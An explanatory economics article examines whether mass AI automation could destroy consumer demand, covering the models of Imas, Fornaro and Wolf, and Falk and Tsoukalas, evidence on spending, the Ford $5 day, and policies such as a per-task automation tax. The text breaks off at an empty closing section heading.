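# Would mass automation destroy consumer demand? The argument, and the 1930s precedent for state spending

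## The claim that automation would leave firms without customers

Most people live mainly on what they earn at work, and firms sell much of what they make to these people. An old worry about machines is therefore that if employers replace most of their workers, they also eliminate the wages that paid for their products, and have nobody left to sell to. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived and widened this worry, because software can now take over office work as well as factory work. Many who share it add that the state would then have to fund consumption itself. They cite the United States in the 1930s, when the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of relief and reform, gave jobs and money to the unemployed.

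The argument can sound like simple arithmetic. It depends, though, on how income turns into spending, and economists have names for the steps.

### Income, spending and output

A bakery pays its staff $1,000 a week. The staff spend the money on rent, groceries and bus fares. The landlord and the grocer use it to pay their own bills, and some of it comes back to the bakery when people buy bread. Economists call this the circular flow. Every dollar a buyer pays ends up as somebody's income, so the value of what a country produces in a year, its gross domestic product (GDP), equals the income people earn from producing it. This complicates the claim that automation would leave firms without customers. If the bakery installs a machine, saves $1,000 in wages and sells as much bread as before, its owner has $1,000 more in profit. The income has moved from the staff to the owner, and the effect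 on demand depends largely on what the owner does with it.

Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output. It consists of consumption by households, investment (firms' purchases of machines, buildings and software, plus new housing), government purchases, and exports minus imports. In the United States, consumption makes up a little over two-thirds of GDP. Households are therefore by far the largest group of customers, although a company that sells servers to data centers may have almost no household customers.

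Potential output is what the economy could produce if all available workers and machines were in use. In a demand slump, total spending is too low to buy that much, so firms produce less and leave workers and machines idle.

Models of automation often divide people into workers, who live on wages, and owners, who live on income from capital such as shares and buildings. The labor share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers as wages, salaries and benefits. Workers' total pay can rise even when the labor share falls. For example, if national income grows from $100 to $130 while the labor share falls from 60% to 53%, total pay rises from $60 to about $69.

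The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is the fraction of an extra dollar of income that a household spends on consumption. A worker who spends 90 cents of that dollar has an MPC of 0.9, and a rich owner who spends 20 cents has an MPC of 0.2. If a dollar moves from the worker to the owner, consumption falls by 70 cents.

The effect can then spread. Suppose everyone's MPC is 0.5 and a customer spends one dollar less in a shop. The shopkeeper then spends 50 cents less elsewhere, the next seller cuts back by 25 cents, and so on until the losses add up to two dollars. The multiplier is the total change in output caused by a one-dollar change in spending. Its general formula is 1/(1 − MPC), so an MPC of 0.8 would give a multiplier of 5. Multipliers in real economies are usually much smaller, because taxes and imports absorb part of each round of spending and central banks react.

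The claim conflicts with Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, which holds that production creates enough income to buy what is produced, so a general lack of demand cannot last. On this view, owners lend or invest the money they do not spend on themselves, and somebody else spends it.

For that to happen, the interest rate has to balance saving and investment. Suppose an economy with no government or foreign trade could produce $100 of output. At a real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) of 2%, households want to consume $80 and firms want to invest $15, so $5 of output goes unsold. At 0%, saving pays less and borrowing costs less, so consumption rises to $82, investment rises to $18, and the economy sells everything it can make. The natural rate of interest, the real rate at which total spending equals potential output, is therefore 0% in this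 example. If the natural rate were far below zero, a limit called the zero lower bound would keep the central bank from lowering rates to match it, because savers would hold cash rather than accept a steeply negative return.

### Who makes the claim

The software entrepreneur Martin Ford made the argument in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009) and returned to it in *Rise of the Robots* (2015). *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, by the economist Alex Imas, quotes the earlier book's central prediction that once automation has gone far enough, "an economy driven by mass-market production must ultimately go into decline". Ford bases this on the circular flow of income, in which the people who depend on jobs for their income are, as a whole, the people who buy the products.

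That is a good reason to expect trouble for firms that sell ordinary goods in volume. It is a reason to expect the whole economy to decline only if no other kind of spending grows to fill the gap.

This argument has come mostly from popular writers. Imas looked at a collection of forecasts of AI-driven growth, found that all of them were positive, and did not see a collapse of demand discussed in the economics papers behind them. Economists do worry about jobs. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed an open letter that listed large-scale job displacement among the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The four-sentence letter does not predict a shortage of customers.

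In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, Robert Reich (2026), US labor secretary in the 1990s, asks who will buy the products that are supposed to justify the $3.2 trillion of AI deals made in the first half of 2026. Reich put the question to people in the AI industry and reports that they had no answer. Some executives expect shorter working weeks, but Reich thinks a four-day week will most likely come with four days' pay, which would leave workers poorer or looking for a second job. Reich argues that unless the public gets a share of the gains, profits will go to a shrinking group of owners and "few of us will be able to buy" the new products.

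Reich is certain that AI will destroy millions of jobs, but the evidence in his column is too thin to justify that certainty. It consists mostly of statements by companies such as IBM and Salesforce, which have cited AI as a reason for layoffs, and warnings from an AI executive and a short-seller. A company with disappointing sales has a motive to tell shareholders that it is cutting staff because of AI.

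The most widely read version of the claim is "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" (Citrini, 2026), an essay written as a fictional memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. Citrini, an investment research firm, posted it on its website on 22 February 2026 and labelled it "a scenario, not a prediction". The investor Alap Shah contributed the idea.

On that imaginary day, US unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The downturn begins when firms lay off office workers, which at first raises profits and share prices. Firms spend the savings on more AI, which makes further layoffs possible. The laid-off workers spend less, so firms that sell to consumers lose revenue and also replace staff with AI to protect their margins. Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake".

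The losses fall on well-paid people. One character, a product manager earning $180,000 a year, ends up driving for Uber for $45,000. Many others make similar moves, which pushes down wages in the jobs they take. Citrini assumes that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so that a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3–4%. People draw on their savings, so the damage doesn't show for two or three quarters. By the second quarter of 2027, real GDP has fallen for two consecutive quarters. Companies then default on their loans, and there are fears about the mortgages of people who had seemed the safest borrowers in the country.

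Citrini also gives the budget of a typical firm, which used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. The example is meant to explain why weak demand does not slow purchases of AI, because the firm's AI budget quadruples while its total costs drop. Employees lose $30 million, AI suppliers gain $15 million, and the firm keeps the remaining $15 million as profit as long as its sales hold up. For the spiral to work, the suppliers and shareholders must spend much less of that money than the employees did, which Citrini mostly assumes.

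There is a similar gap in the essay's best-known phrase, "Ghost GDP", which means output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. This cannot be literally true, because the accounts record output that somebody bought or that a firm added to its stock. The phrase is coherent if Citrini means that the income from this output no longer passes through households that live on wages. In the scenario, the labor share falls from 56% of GDP in 2024 to 46% four years later.

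The social media post that launched the essay still drew 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the essay had helped cause that week's dip in share prices. Replies came within days, including a rebuttal from the trading firm Citadel Securities, reported in Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026).

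### What "collapse" can mean

The word "collapse" covers three different claims, although Ford, Reich and Citrini seem to be describing one event. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. Suppose an economy can produce $100 of goods a year and sells all of them, and AI then doubles its potential output to $200.

Spending might rise only to $130. The economy would then be in a demand slump, with more than a third of its capacity idle, even though it would be 30% richer than before.

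Spending might instead drop to $90, leaving output lower than it was before the new technology arrived. This is a much stronger claim, because it requires the loss of workers' spending to outweigh everything that cheaper goods, new products and new investment add.

Or spending might rise all the way to $200, with owners, firms and the government doing nearly all of it. Output then doesn't fall, and firms have plenty of customers. But a large part of the population has lost its wages and can buy very little, even though goods are cheap.

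Ford claims that the economy would decline, which means that output would fall. Reich mainly claims that many people will be unable to buy, though the question in the title and a remark that AI companies will be worth little without enough demand also suggest a slump. Citrini begins with people who cannot buy while GDP is still growing quickly, then describes output falling in 2027. The essay treats this as a single process, but people's inability to buy reduces output only if the owners' spending fails to make up the difference.

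The distinction also matters for policy. Anything that raises total spending can help against a slump, including lower interest rates or a boom in data center construction, but neither of these does much for a person with no wage and no shares, who needs another source of income. Imas argues that automation could greatly harm people's welfare while the economy kept growing, so GDP is a poor measure of that harm.

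### The US economy at the end of 2026

The United States is far from the situation these writers describe. Unemployment fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to official figures reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). It fell partly because people stopped looking for work. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and the labor force has shrunk by 1 million in a year. Economists disagreed about whether the labor market was weak or had run out of available workers.

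Hourly wages rose 3% over the year and prices rose 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than it had a year earlier. A shortage of spending does not usually come with inflation that high, although supply disruptions can also push prices up. None of this refutes Citrini's scenario, in which the unemployment rate also stays steady through 2026.

The labor share is more consistent with the worry. It was 52.8% in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Nordqvist's *U.S. businesses produced more per hour* (2026) explains that this measure, which goes back to 1947, compares workers' compensation with the value added by businesses outside farming. By a broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of all domestic income in the third quarter. That puts 2026 on course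 to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Citrini's starting figure of 56% for 2024 is higher than both, but the measures have different denominators, so the gap does not show a fall. These figures also don't show how much of the decline is due to AI.

Evidence on young workers, whom employers might stop hiring first, is mixed. The Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell relative to that of their peers in other jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied Danish workers of all ages in exposed occupations and found that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in the first two years.

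The claim concerns an economy with far less employment than the current one. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists official figures showing that 59.3% of the US population of working age and above had a job in November. Most households could still pay for what they bought out of wages.

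## How lost wages become lost sales

If automation eliminated most wages, that money would go to the owners of firms instead. Total sales would fall only if the owners spent a smaller share of it than the workers had, and if their savings did not finance other spending, such as on new factories or houses. In that case, firms would have unsold goods. If they cut production instead of lowering prices until everything sold, they would lay off more people and lose more sales.

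Until recently, economists had barely modelled how wages lost to AI could reduce sales. *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity* (Gries and Naudé, 2018) was an early exception. In its growth model, weak demand can hold back output. Gries and Naudé thought mass job losses unlikely, and wanted to explain why wages and productivity were growing so slowly despite progress in AI. Two models from 2026 deal with an actual fall in output. One is in Alex Imas's essay on whether AI could shrink the economy.

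### An island where the owners have had enough

Imas begins with a parable about an island with 100 workers and 10 owners. They all live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend everything they earn on food. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. When someone invents nets that catch fish by themselves, the fishermen move to the coconut groves, where they still earn wages, and cheap fish may even leave them better off. Then someone invents an automatic coconut harvester. The island has no other work, so the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units of food, but the owners want only 200, so nobody has a reason to run the machines harder or build more of them.

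Growth models usually rule out this loss of sales by assuming that the economy sells whatever it can make. Under Hulten's theorem, which applies in such models, making an input cheaper raises output in proportion to that input's share of total costs. If a sector's labor costs equal 10% of GDP, cutting them to zero raises GDP by about 10%.

Imas's model drops the assumption. Firms make only what people will buy, and leave machines idle if there are too few buyers. Consumption has two parts. Baseline consumption is what households spend whatever their current income. It grows when automation makes goods cheaper, but only up to a ceiling, because people eventually have enough toasters and cars. The other part is income multiplied by the average MPC, in which each group counts according to its share of national income. Since output equals consumption here,

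output = baseline consumption / (1 − average MPC).

In Imas's example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar of income, and owners spend 20 cents. AI cuts workers' share of total income from 60% to 5% and lowers prices by 30%.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average MPC | 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | 38 | 40 |
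| Output | 38 / (1 − 0.62) = 100 | 40 / (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52 |

Output nearly halves, although the economy could make far more than before. Workers' income drops from 60 to less than 3, while owners' income still rises from 40 to about 50.

Two assumptions produce this result. The first is that owners already have almost everything they want, so lower prices barely lead them to buy more. Imas gives the example of artificial light, which became about 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s without people using 40,000 times as much of it. The second is that nobody invests, so a dollar that an owner saves drops out of spending instead of funding a power station or a mortgage. That is a severe simplification, and Imas also works out a version with investment, in which output can still fall if interest rates cannot drop far enough.

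Imas says AI will probably not shrink the economy, partly because the labor share would have to fall a very long way, and even fast automation would leave people some work that depends on physical presence, trust or legal responsibility. This reason is weaker than it looks, because how far the labor share would have to fall depends on how much more people buy when goods get cheaper. In the example, baseline consumption rises by only 5%, so output starts to fall once the labor share drops below 57%. If baseline consumption rose by half, to 57, the labor share would have to drop below 33%. If it rose above 80, output would grow even if wages disappeared.

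The better reason for doubt is that people keep finding new things to want. They now spend money on air conditioning, foreign travel, cosmetic surgery and video games, which earlier generations could not have bought. Imas suggests that rich owners could likewise spend money on AI companions or treatments to extend life. Such products would also give firms something to invest in. Imas adds that governments would probably respond before GDP began to shrink, for instance with more social insurance.

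### How a small shift can cause a slump

The labor share in Imas's example falls by 55 percentage points. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, by the economists Fornaro and Wolf (2026), a three-point change reduces output.

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, production consists of many tasks. Machines can do some of them, people do the rest, and firms automate every task they can because machines are cheaper. The fraction of tasks that machines do, J, then equals the capital share, the fraction of national income that goes to owners. The labor share is 1 − J. The model represents progress in AI as a rise in J.

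In Fornaro and Wolf's model, workers have no savings and spend all their wages. Owners, the richest tenth of the population, value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys, and they save a larger fraction of their income as their income grows. Wages are sticky (their dollar amounts adjust slowly), so weak demand leads to unemployment. The central bank holds the real interest rate fixed, an assumption chosen to show what automation does when nobody responds to it.

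The size of the slump follows from a short derivation, which is simplest if firms invest just enough to replace worn-out machines. Call output Y. Workers earn (1 − J)Y and spend all of it. Call everything else that people buy S: the owners' consumption plus the replacement of machines. Total spending equals output, so

Y = (1 − J)Y + S, which means that JY = S.

JY is the owners' income. Replacement spending is constant, and the owners' consumption depends on the interest rate, which is fixed, and on the value of their capital. That value is just their income divided by a constant (the interest rate plus the rate at which machines wear out). S therefore depends on nothing that changes except JY itself, and the value of JY that balanced the equation before the automation still balances it afterwards. If JY stays the same while J goes up, Y has to go down in the same proportion:

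new output / old output = old capital share / new capital share.

When the capital share rises from 0.40 to 0.43, output falls to 0.40/0.43 = 93% of its old level. Suppose output starts at $100, with workers earning $60 and owners $40. Automation shifts $3 of income from workers to owners, who spend only part of it. Sales fall, firms lay people off, those people buy less, and sales fall again. This continues until the owners' income is back to $40. That is now 43% of output, so output is $93 and workers earn $53. Workers lose nearly 12% of their income because both output and their share of it have fallen.

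Fornaro and Wolf set the productivity of machines so that the same automation would raise potential output by 10%, from $100 to $110. Actual output falls to $93, so the economy is in a slump and also poorer than before. Each remaining worker produces more, so employment falls by more than output. Fornaro and Wolf call their choice of numbers "highly speculative".

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation can still cause a slump when firms choose how much to invest. Automation gives firms more uses for machines, but they also expect weaker sales, and at a fixed interest rate the two effects cancel exactly. The fixed rate matters far more, because the same automation causes a boom if the central bank instead adjusts the rate to keep everyone employed. Fornaro and Wolf do not claim that a slump is the most likely outcome.

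Fornaro and Wolf call the position of an individual firm a "paradox of productivity". A firm that automates has lower costs, so it can charge less and sell more. But total demand is 7% lower because other firms have automated too. If automation cuts the firm's costs by 5%, it ends up selling about 2% fewer goods than it did before anyone automated. It was still right to automate, because it would have sold even less with the old technology. The paradox is milder in their numerical example, where the values they use imply that a machine does a newly automated task about 23% more cheaply than a worker. Automating firms therefore sell more goods, while the other firms sell fewer.

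The slump also barely affects the owners. They get 43% of $93 instead of 40% of $100, which is $40 either way, and their consumption does not change. The match is exact only in this simple version of the model, but it means that total sales could fall without making the firms' owners any poorer.

In models with more varied households, automation does not always cause a slump. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models households that differ in skill and wealth. In its optimistic case, automation raises total consumption, so firms as a group have enough customers. But the many low-skilled households with little wealth consume less than before, because machines compete with them for work and they own almost nothing that earns a return.

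### How much of an extra dollar people spend

Both 2026 models assume that owners spend much less of an extra dollar than workers do. In Imas's model, workers spend 90 cents of it and owners spend 20. The evidence mostly supports a gap, but perhaps a smaller one than that.

Economists often measure the MPC by tracking how people spend unexpected money. In a French experiment, Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (2023) gave randomly chosen households 300 euros on prepaid debit cards and followed their main bank accounts. People who could use the money freely spent 23% of it within a month. A second group, whose money expired after three weeks, spent 61%, according to the published version, *Five Facts about MPCs* (2025). MPCs were high even among people with plenty of money in the bank. In *Mental Accounts and Consumption Sensitivity across the Distribution of Liquid Assets*, Graham and McDowall (2026)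 also found that households with large balances spend substantially more once income arrives, though they could have spent the money earlier.

High earners in Denmark seem to behave similarly. Researchers using Danish tax records from 2000 to 2016 report on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy that people in the top tax bracket spend 60% of a temporary rise in income within a year.

This evidence doesn't settle how owners would use the profits from automation, because a payment of 300 euros is trivial to a rich household and people in a top tax bracket may live mainly on salaries. The measurements are also sensitive to method. *Eliciting the Marginal Propensity to Consume in Surveys* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which question wording had a large effect on the average MPC. Across methods, averages range from below 0.1 to over 0.5.

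If owners had a higher MPC, output in Imas's example would still collapse, though by somewhat less. Suppose their MPC is 0.6, as in Denmark, and baseline consumption starts at 22 so that output is still 100 before AI. If baseline consumption again rises by about 5%, output falls to about 60 instead of 52. Owners spend more of what they gain, but the multiplier is also larger, so each lost dollar of spending reduces output by more. The collapse therefore depends less on the exact MPC of owners than on the assumption that nobody invests their savings.

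Owners may also receive their gains as higher share prices, and people spend very little of such gains. According to a Federal Reserve note (2025), US consumption recovered weakly after the Great Recession of 2007–09 partly because households were becoming less inclined to spend out of their wealth. The consulting firm RSM (2026) cites the note's estimates that households spend 1.18 cents for each extra dollar of stock wealth and 5.15 cents for each extra dollar of housing wealth.

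These figures are much smaller than Imas's MPC of 0.2 because they measure spending out of wealth, not income. At the 5.5% return that Fornaro and Wolf assume, a lasting income of $1 a year is worth about $18. Owners in their model spend 1% of any extra wealth each year, so they would spend about 18 cents of that dollar, close to Imas's figure. An MPC of about 0.2 is therefore plausible for people who live on large holdings of shares, but probably too low for well-paid professionals.

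### How much the top tenth buys

American households spent an average of $81,905 in 2025, out of an average pre-tax income of $110,847, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026). Estimates of the richest households' share of total spending differ by a factor of two.

The highest well-known estimate comes from Moody's Analytics, which attributes 45.8% of consumer spending in 2025 to the tenth of Americans with the highest incomes. Moody's had put the share at 49.2% in mid-2025, before it changed its method to account for taxes, according to a Bloomberg column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which asks households what they buy, found a share of 22.9% in 2024, slightly lower than ten years earlier. *Have U.S. consumers gone "K-shaped"?* (Horwich, 2026) reports a share of 25.7% for 2023 from an experimental government series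 that combines this survey with the national accounts. The share in that series has hardly moved since 2000.

Moody's infers each income group's spending by estimating how much the group saves, using Federal Reserve data on wealth, and counting the rest of its disposable income as spending. The economist Antoine Levy objects that the resulting share for the top tenth is implausibly high. Most estimates give the top tenth 30–37% of income after taxes and benefits, and its share of spending should be lower than that because people with high incomes save more. Mark Zandi, the chief economist at Moody's, concedes that the level is uncertain but insists that the share has risen over the past 30 to 35 years. But the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics estimates that the wealthiest households' share has been roughly stable at 40% for 25 years, according to Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped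 dynamics* (2026).

The household survey has the opposite fault, because it misses many rich people. The Dallas Fed found that the top fifth receives about 47% of income in the survey's sample, but 60% in a Federal Reserve survey that covers affluent households better. The top tenth's true share of consumer spending is probably between 23% and 46%. Citrini's scenario assumes more than half, which is above even Moody's estimate.

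More recent figures are inconclusive. In June 2026 Moody's attributed 60% of spending to the richest fifth, and said that this group's spending had grown by 4% after inflation over the year to the first quarter, while everyone else's had not grown (Pringle, 2026, *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*). By August the spending gap seemed to be narrowing (Liebergen, 2026, *The spending gap between wealthy and lower-income Americans may be narrowing*), though economists warned that borrowing might make the figures misleading.

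If the rich do a large share of the spending, that partly undercuts the automation argument, because moving income to them then reduces demand less. If the top tenth receives 30–37% of disposable income and does 23% of the spending, it spends roughly half to 70% as much per dollar as everyone else does. The two models depend on such a gap, but they assume a much wider one. If the same people did 46% of the spending, they would be spending more per dollar than everyone else, and moving income to them would not reduce demand. Citrini avoids this difficulty with a scenario in which AI takes the high earners' own jobs. Many people in the top tenth by income live on salaries, and a lawyer who loses a $300,000 job buys less, whatever the owners do.

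### What households cut when the pay stops

In the models, a worker's lost wage becomes a loss of sales almost immediately. The best evidence on this comes from *Consumer Spending During Unemployment* (2019), in which Ganong and Noel studied the bank records of 182,361 American households that received unemployment benefits between January 2014 and June 2016. They tracked each household's monthly spending, mostly on nondurable items such as groceries, fuel and restaurant meals, and used employed households to remove the effects of season and inflation.

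Spending dropped by 6% when people became unemployed, then fell by less than 1% a month while they received benefits, usually for six months. When the benefits ran out, it dropped by another 12% in a single month. Households still without work cut their grocery spending by 16% and their out-of-pocket medical spending by 14%. Ganong and Noel add in *Consumer spending during unemployment*, a summary for Microeconomic Insights, that all 22 types of spending they measured fell.

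The end of the benefits caused the second drop. In Florida, where benefits lasted only four months at the time, spending dropped after four months and stayed level after six. If the cause had been some other effect of six months out of work, such as employers becoming less willing to hire, spending in Florida would have dropped after six months too.

Most unemployed people knew their unemployment benefits were about to end, yet did not cut spending beforehand. They also made little use of savings or credit. Households that used up their benefits had drawn down their assets by an average of $1,389, and new credit card debt paid for less than 0.5% of monthly consumption. Households with few liquid assets cut spending more, both when they lost their jobs and when the benefits ended.

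Ganong and Noel also estimated the MPC by comparing states with more and less generous benefits. An extra dollar of benefits raised spending on nondurables by 27 cents within about a month. The full response is probably much larger, because this figure excludes durable goods, some other purchases and any later spending. Scaling up from food purchases gives a rough estimate of 77 cents, not far from the 90 cents Imas assumes for workers.

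These results partly fit Citrini's timing. In the essay, savings delay the visible damage from layoffs by two or three quarters. For the households that Ganong and Noel studied, most of the delay came from unemployment benefits, which lasted about two quarters. A manager with a large investment account could keep spending for longer.

The size of the payments matters as well as how long they last. During the pandemic, the United States made the largest expansion of unemployment benefits in its history. Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2021) found that spending responded to the extra money more strongly than standard models predicted, and that while the money was available, spending did not fall as it usually does after job loss.

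In the 2014–16 data, spending was only about a fifth lower even after the benefits had stopped. People who lost their jobs had usually not lived on that wage alone. In states with six months of benefits, they had earned 64% of their household's income on average, and another person's pay often continued. Most unemployed people could also expect to find work again. If machines took most jobs, the second wage would be at risk too, and households would have much less reason to spend their savings while waiting for a new job.

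## Why firms would automate even if it cost them their customers

If lost wages turn into lost sales, firms would seem to have a reason to keep people in work. The usual example is Henry Ford, who supposedly raised pay so that his workers could afford his cars.

On 5 January 1914 Ford announced a minimum of $5 for an eight-hour day, when the company had been paying $2.34 for nine hours, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Women did not qualify until October 1916. Half of the $5 was officially a share of "profits", and workers received that half only if they met the company's standards of efficiency and home life, according to SUNY Press' *The Five Dollar Day*.

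The public wanted every car Ford could build, according to The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan. But the moving assembly line had reduced skilled work to dull, repetitive tasks, and workers kept leaving. In 1913 the company hired 50,448 people to maintain an average workforce of 13,623, a turnover rate of 370%. On an ordinary day it had to fill 1,300 or 1,400 places with inexperienced replacements.

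Raff and Summers (1987), in *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?*, conclude that Ford more than doubled pay because of labor problems like these. An efficiency wage is one that an employer sets above the going rate because better-paid people stay longer and work harder. Raff and Summers found that after the raise, people queued for jobs at Ford, and productivity and profits rose. Writing alone in *Wage Determination Theory and the Five-Dollar Day at Ford* (online 2009), Raff agrees that Ford paid more than the men could have earned elsewhere, but finds efficiency-wage theories an implausible explanation. Ford also dreaded unions, and unhappy workers were easy to organize. Whichever motive mattered most, they all had to do with running the factory rather than selling cars to its workers.

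Ford could not have paid for the raise by selling cars to its own workers anyway. If all 13,623 of them had bought a new Ford every year, they would have bought only a small share of the well over 100,000 cars the company was making. If a worker had spent a fifth of the extra $2.66 a day on Ford cars, and a third of the price was profit, the company would have got back about 18 cents a day. Workers at an ordinary firm cannot buy everything it makes with their wages, because the price of the goods also has to cover materials and profit.

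The other famous story is about Walter Reuther, the leader of the United Auto Workers. Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, shows Reuther around an automated factory and asks how he will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther replies, "Henry, how are you going to get them to buy your cars?" Garson O'Toole of the website Quote Investigator looked for the exchange's origin, and Lighter (2014), in *Quote in the News*, reproduces his findings. Reuther described a similar conversation from the early 1950s, but with an unnamed company official. The earliest evidence O'Toole found dates from a union conference on automation in November 1954.

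A carmaker that replaces its staff with robots saves its whole payroll and loses a few thousand customers at most, because other companies' workers can still buy its cars. It can no longer rely on those buyers when the other companies replace their workers with robots too.

### Who bears the lost sales

In March 2026 Falk and Tsoukalas published a model of this problem, "The AI Layoff Trap". It describes a sector of N identical firms whose customers include the sector's own workers. A person costs w per task and an AI system costs c, so a firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. The displaced worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage, through a new job or benefits, for example. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by

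ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firms share total sales equally, so the firm that automates the task loses only ℓ/N and its rivals lose the rest. The rivals' loss is a demand externality, meaning sales that firms lose because of another firm's layoffs.

Firms also have to fit AI into their operations, and this gets harder as they move on to less suitable tasks. In the model, the cost of integrating one more task is k times the share of tasks already automated. A firm stops when this cost has used up what it gains from the next task, which happens at an automation rate of

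(s − ℓ/N)/k.

If the firms made the decision together to maximize their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of sales and stop earlier, at

(s − ℓ)/k.

Take one of the cases that Falk and Tsoukalas use as an illustration, with w = 1, c = 0.3, λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and k = 1. Then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. If there are very many firms, ℓ/N is close to zero and each firm automates 70% of its tasks. The best rate for all of them together is 35%. With wages of $1 per task, the accounts for every 100 tasks look like this:

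| | 35 tasks automated | 70 tasks automated |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved, minus the price of AI | $24.5 | $49.0 |
| Cost of integration | $6.1 | $24.5 |
| Sales lost | $12.3 | $24.5 |
| Owners' gain | $6.1 | $0 |
| Workers' loss of income | $24.5 | $49.0 |

At 70% automation, the owners earn the same as they did before anyone automated, and the workers have lost almost half their income. But no firm would cut back on its own. A firm that returned to 35% alone would earn $6.1 less per 100 tasks, because it would give up savings while its rivals' layoffs continued to reduce its sales.

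A monopolist would stop at 35%, because it has no rivals to bear part of the loss. The problem is therefore worst in industries with many small competitors. This conclusion is unusual because most worries about AI and market power concern a few very large companies.

If integration costs nothing, firms automate either every task or none, and automating every task can leave owners worse off than automating none. Suppose ten firms can each save 40 cents per task, and each automated task costs the sector 80 cents in sales, split evenly among the firms. A firm that automates a task saves 40 cents and loses 8 cents in sales. When all ten automate, each loses 80 cents in sales per task and ends up 40 cents poorer. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by automating whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if none did.

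Even if firms understood this, they might be unable to agree to stop. A firm that promised restraint would gain by breaking the promise, and its rivals could not easily see how much of its work it had automated. By the time they found out, the firm would have paid for the automation and would be unlikely to reverse it. Partial agreements would help somewhat, but if half the firms in the 70% example formed a coalition and took account of one another's sales, they would still automate 52.5% of their tasks. Bargaining with workers does not solve the problem either. Severance pay makes layoffs more expensive and gives the people laid off something to spend, but the owners of other firms bear most of the lost sales and have no part in the negotiation.

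### Which policies change the decision

Falk and Tsoukalas compare several policies by asking whether they bring the firms' choice closer to the best joint rate. The differences are easier to see with seven firms, the number in their illustration. Each firm then loses 5 cents of sales per task it automates, and they settle on 65% instead of 70%. Applying the model's formulas gives these rates:

| Policy | Rate firms choose | Best joint rate |
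|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Displaced workers recover 80% of their pay instead of 30% | 69% | 60% |
| Tax of 30 cents per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income gives everyone the same payment whether they have a job or not. People spend more, so firms sell more, but a firm still saves 70 cents and loses 5 when it automates a task. A profits tax doesn't change the firm's decision either. If the state takes 30% of profits, the firm keeps 70% of whatever it makes, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable after it. Both policies can still be useful. A basic income, for example, could keep people fed and housed while firms automated just as fast as before.

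Retraining and wage insurance narrow the gap by raising the best joint rate of automation, because automation reduces sales less when displaced workers get most of their income back. These policies barely affect what firms do, and in the table firms automate slightly more. If workers moved into better-paid jobs than the ones they lost, the externality would become positive and firms would automate too little.

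The tax per task works because it charges each firm for the sales other firms lose when it automates. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax and apply the same reasoning to pollution. The right rate is ℓ(1 − 1/N), or 30 cents here. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that the state would have to measure how much each firm automates, and that a tax in one country could drive automation abroad.

The paper presents the tax as a benefit to owners as well as workers, but whether owners benefit depends heavily on who gets the revenue. At 35% automation, firms would pay $10.50 in tax per 100 tasks and gain only $6.10 from automating. If the state returned the revenue to them, they would keep the full $6.10 gain, compared with $1.60 without the tax. If it gave the revenue to workers, who spent half of it on the sector's products, owners would gain only about 90 cents. Business support for the tax would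 therefore probably be weaker than the phrase "harms both workers and firm owners" suggests.

The claim that only a tax on automation can solve the problem is also too strong. A 30-cent subsidy for each task that a person still does would reduce the saving from automation by the same amount. If the state funded it in a way that didn't affect the firms' choice, the firms would again stop at 35%. Fornaro and Wolf favor employment subsidies or lower taxes on labor in their own model, partly because these support workers' spending.

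### How far to trust the model

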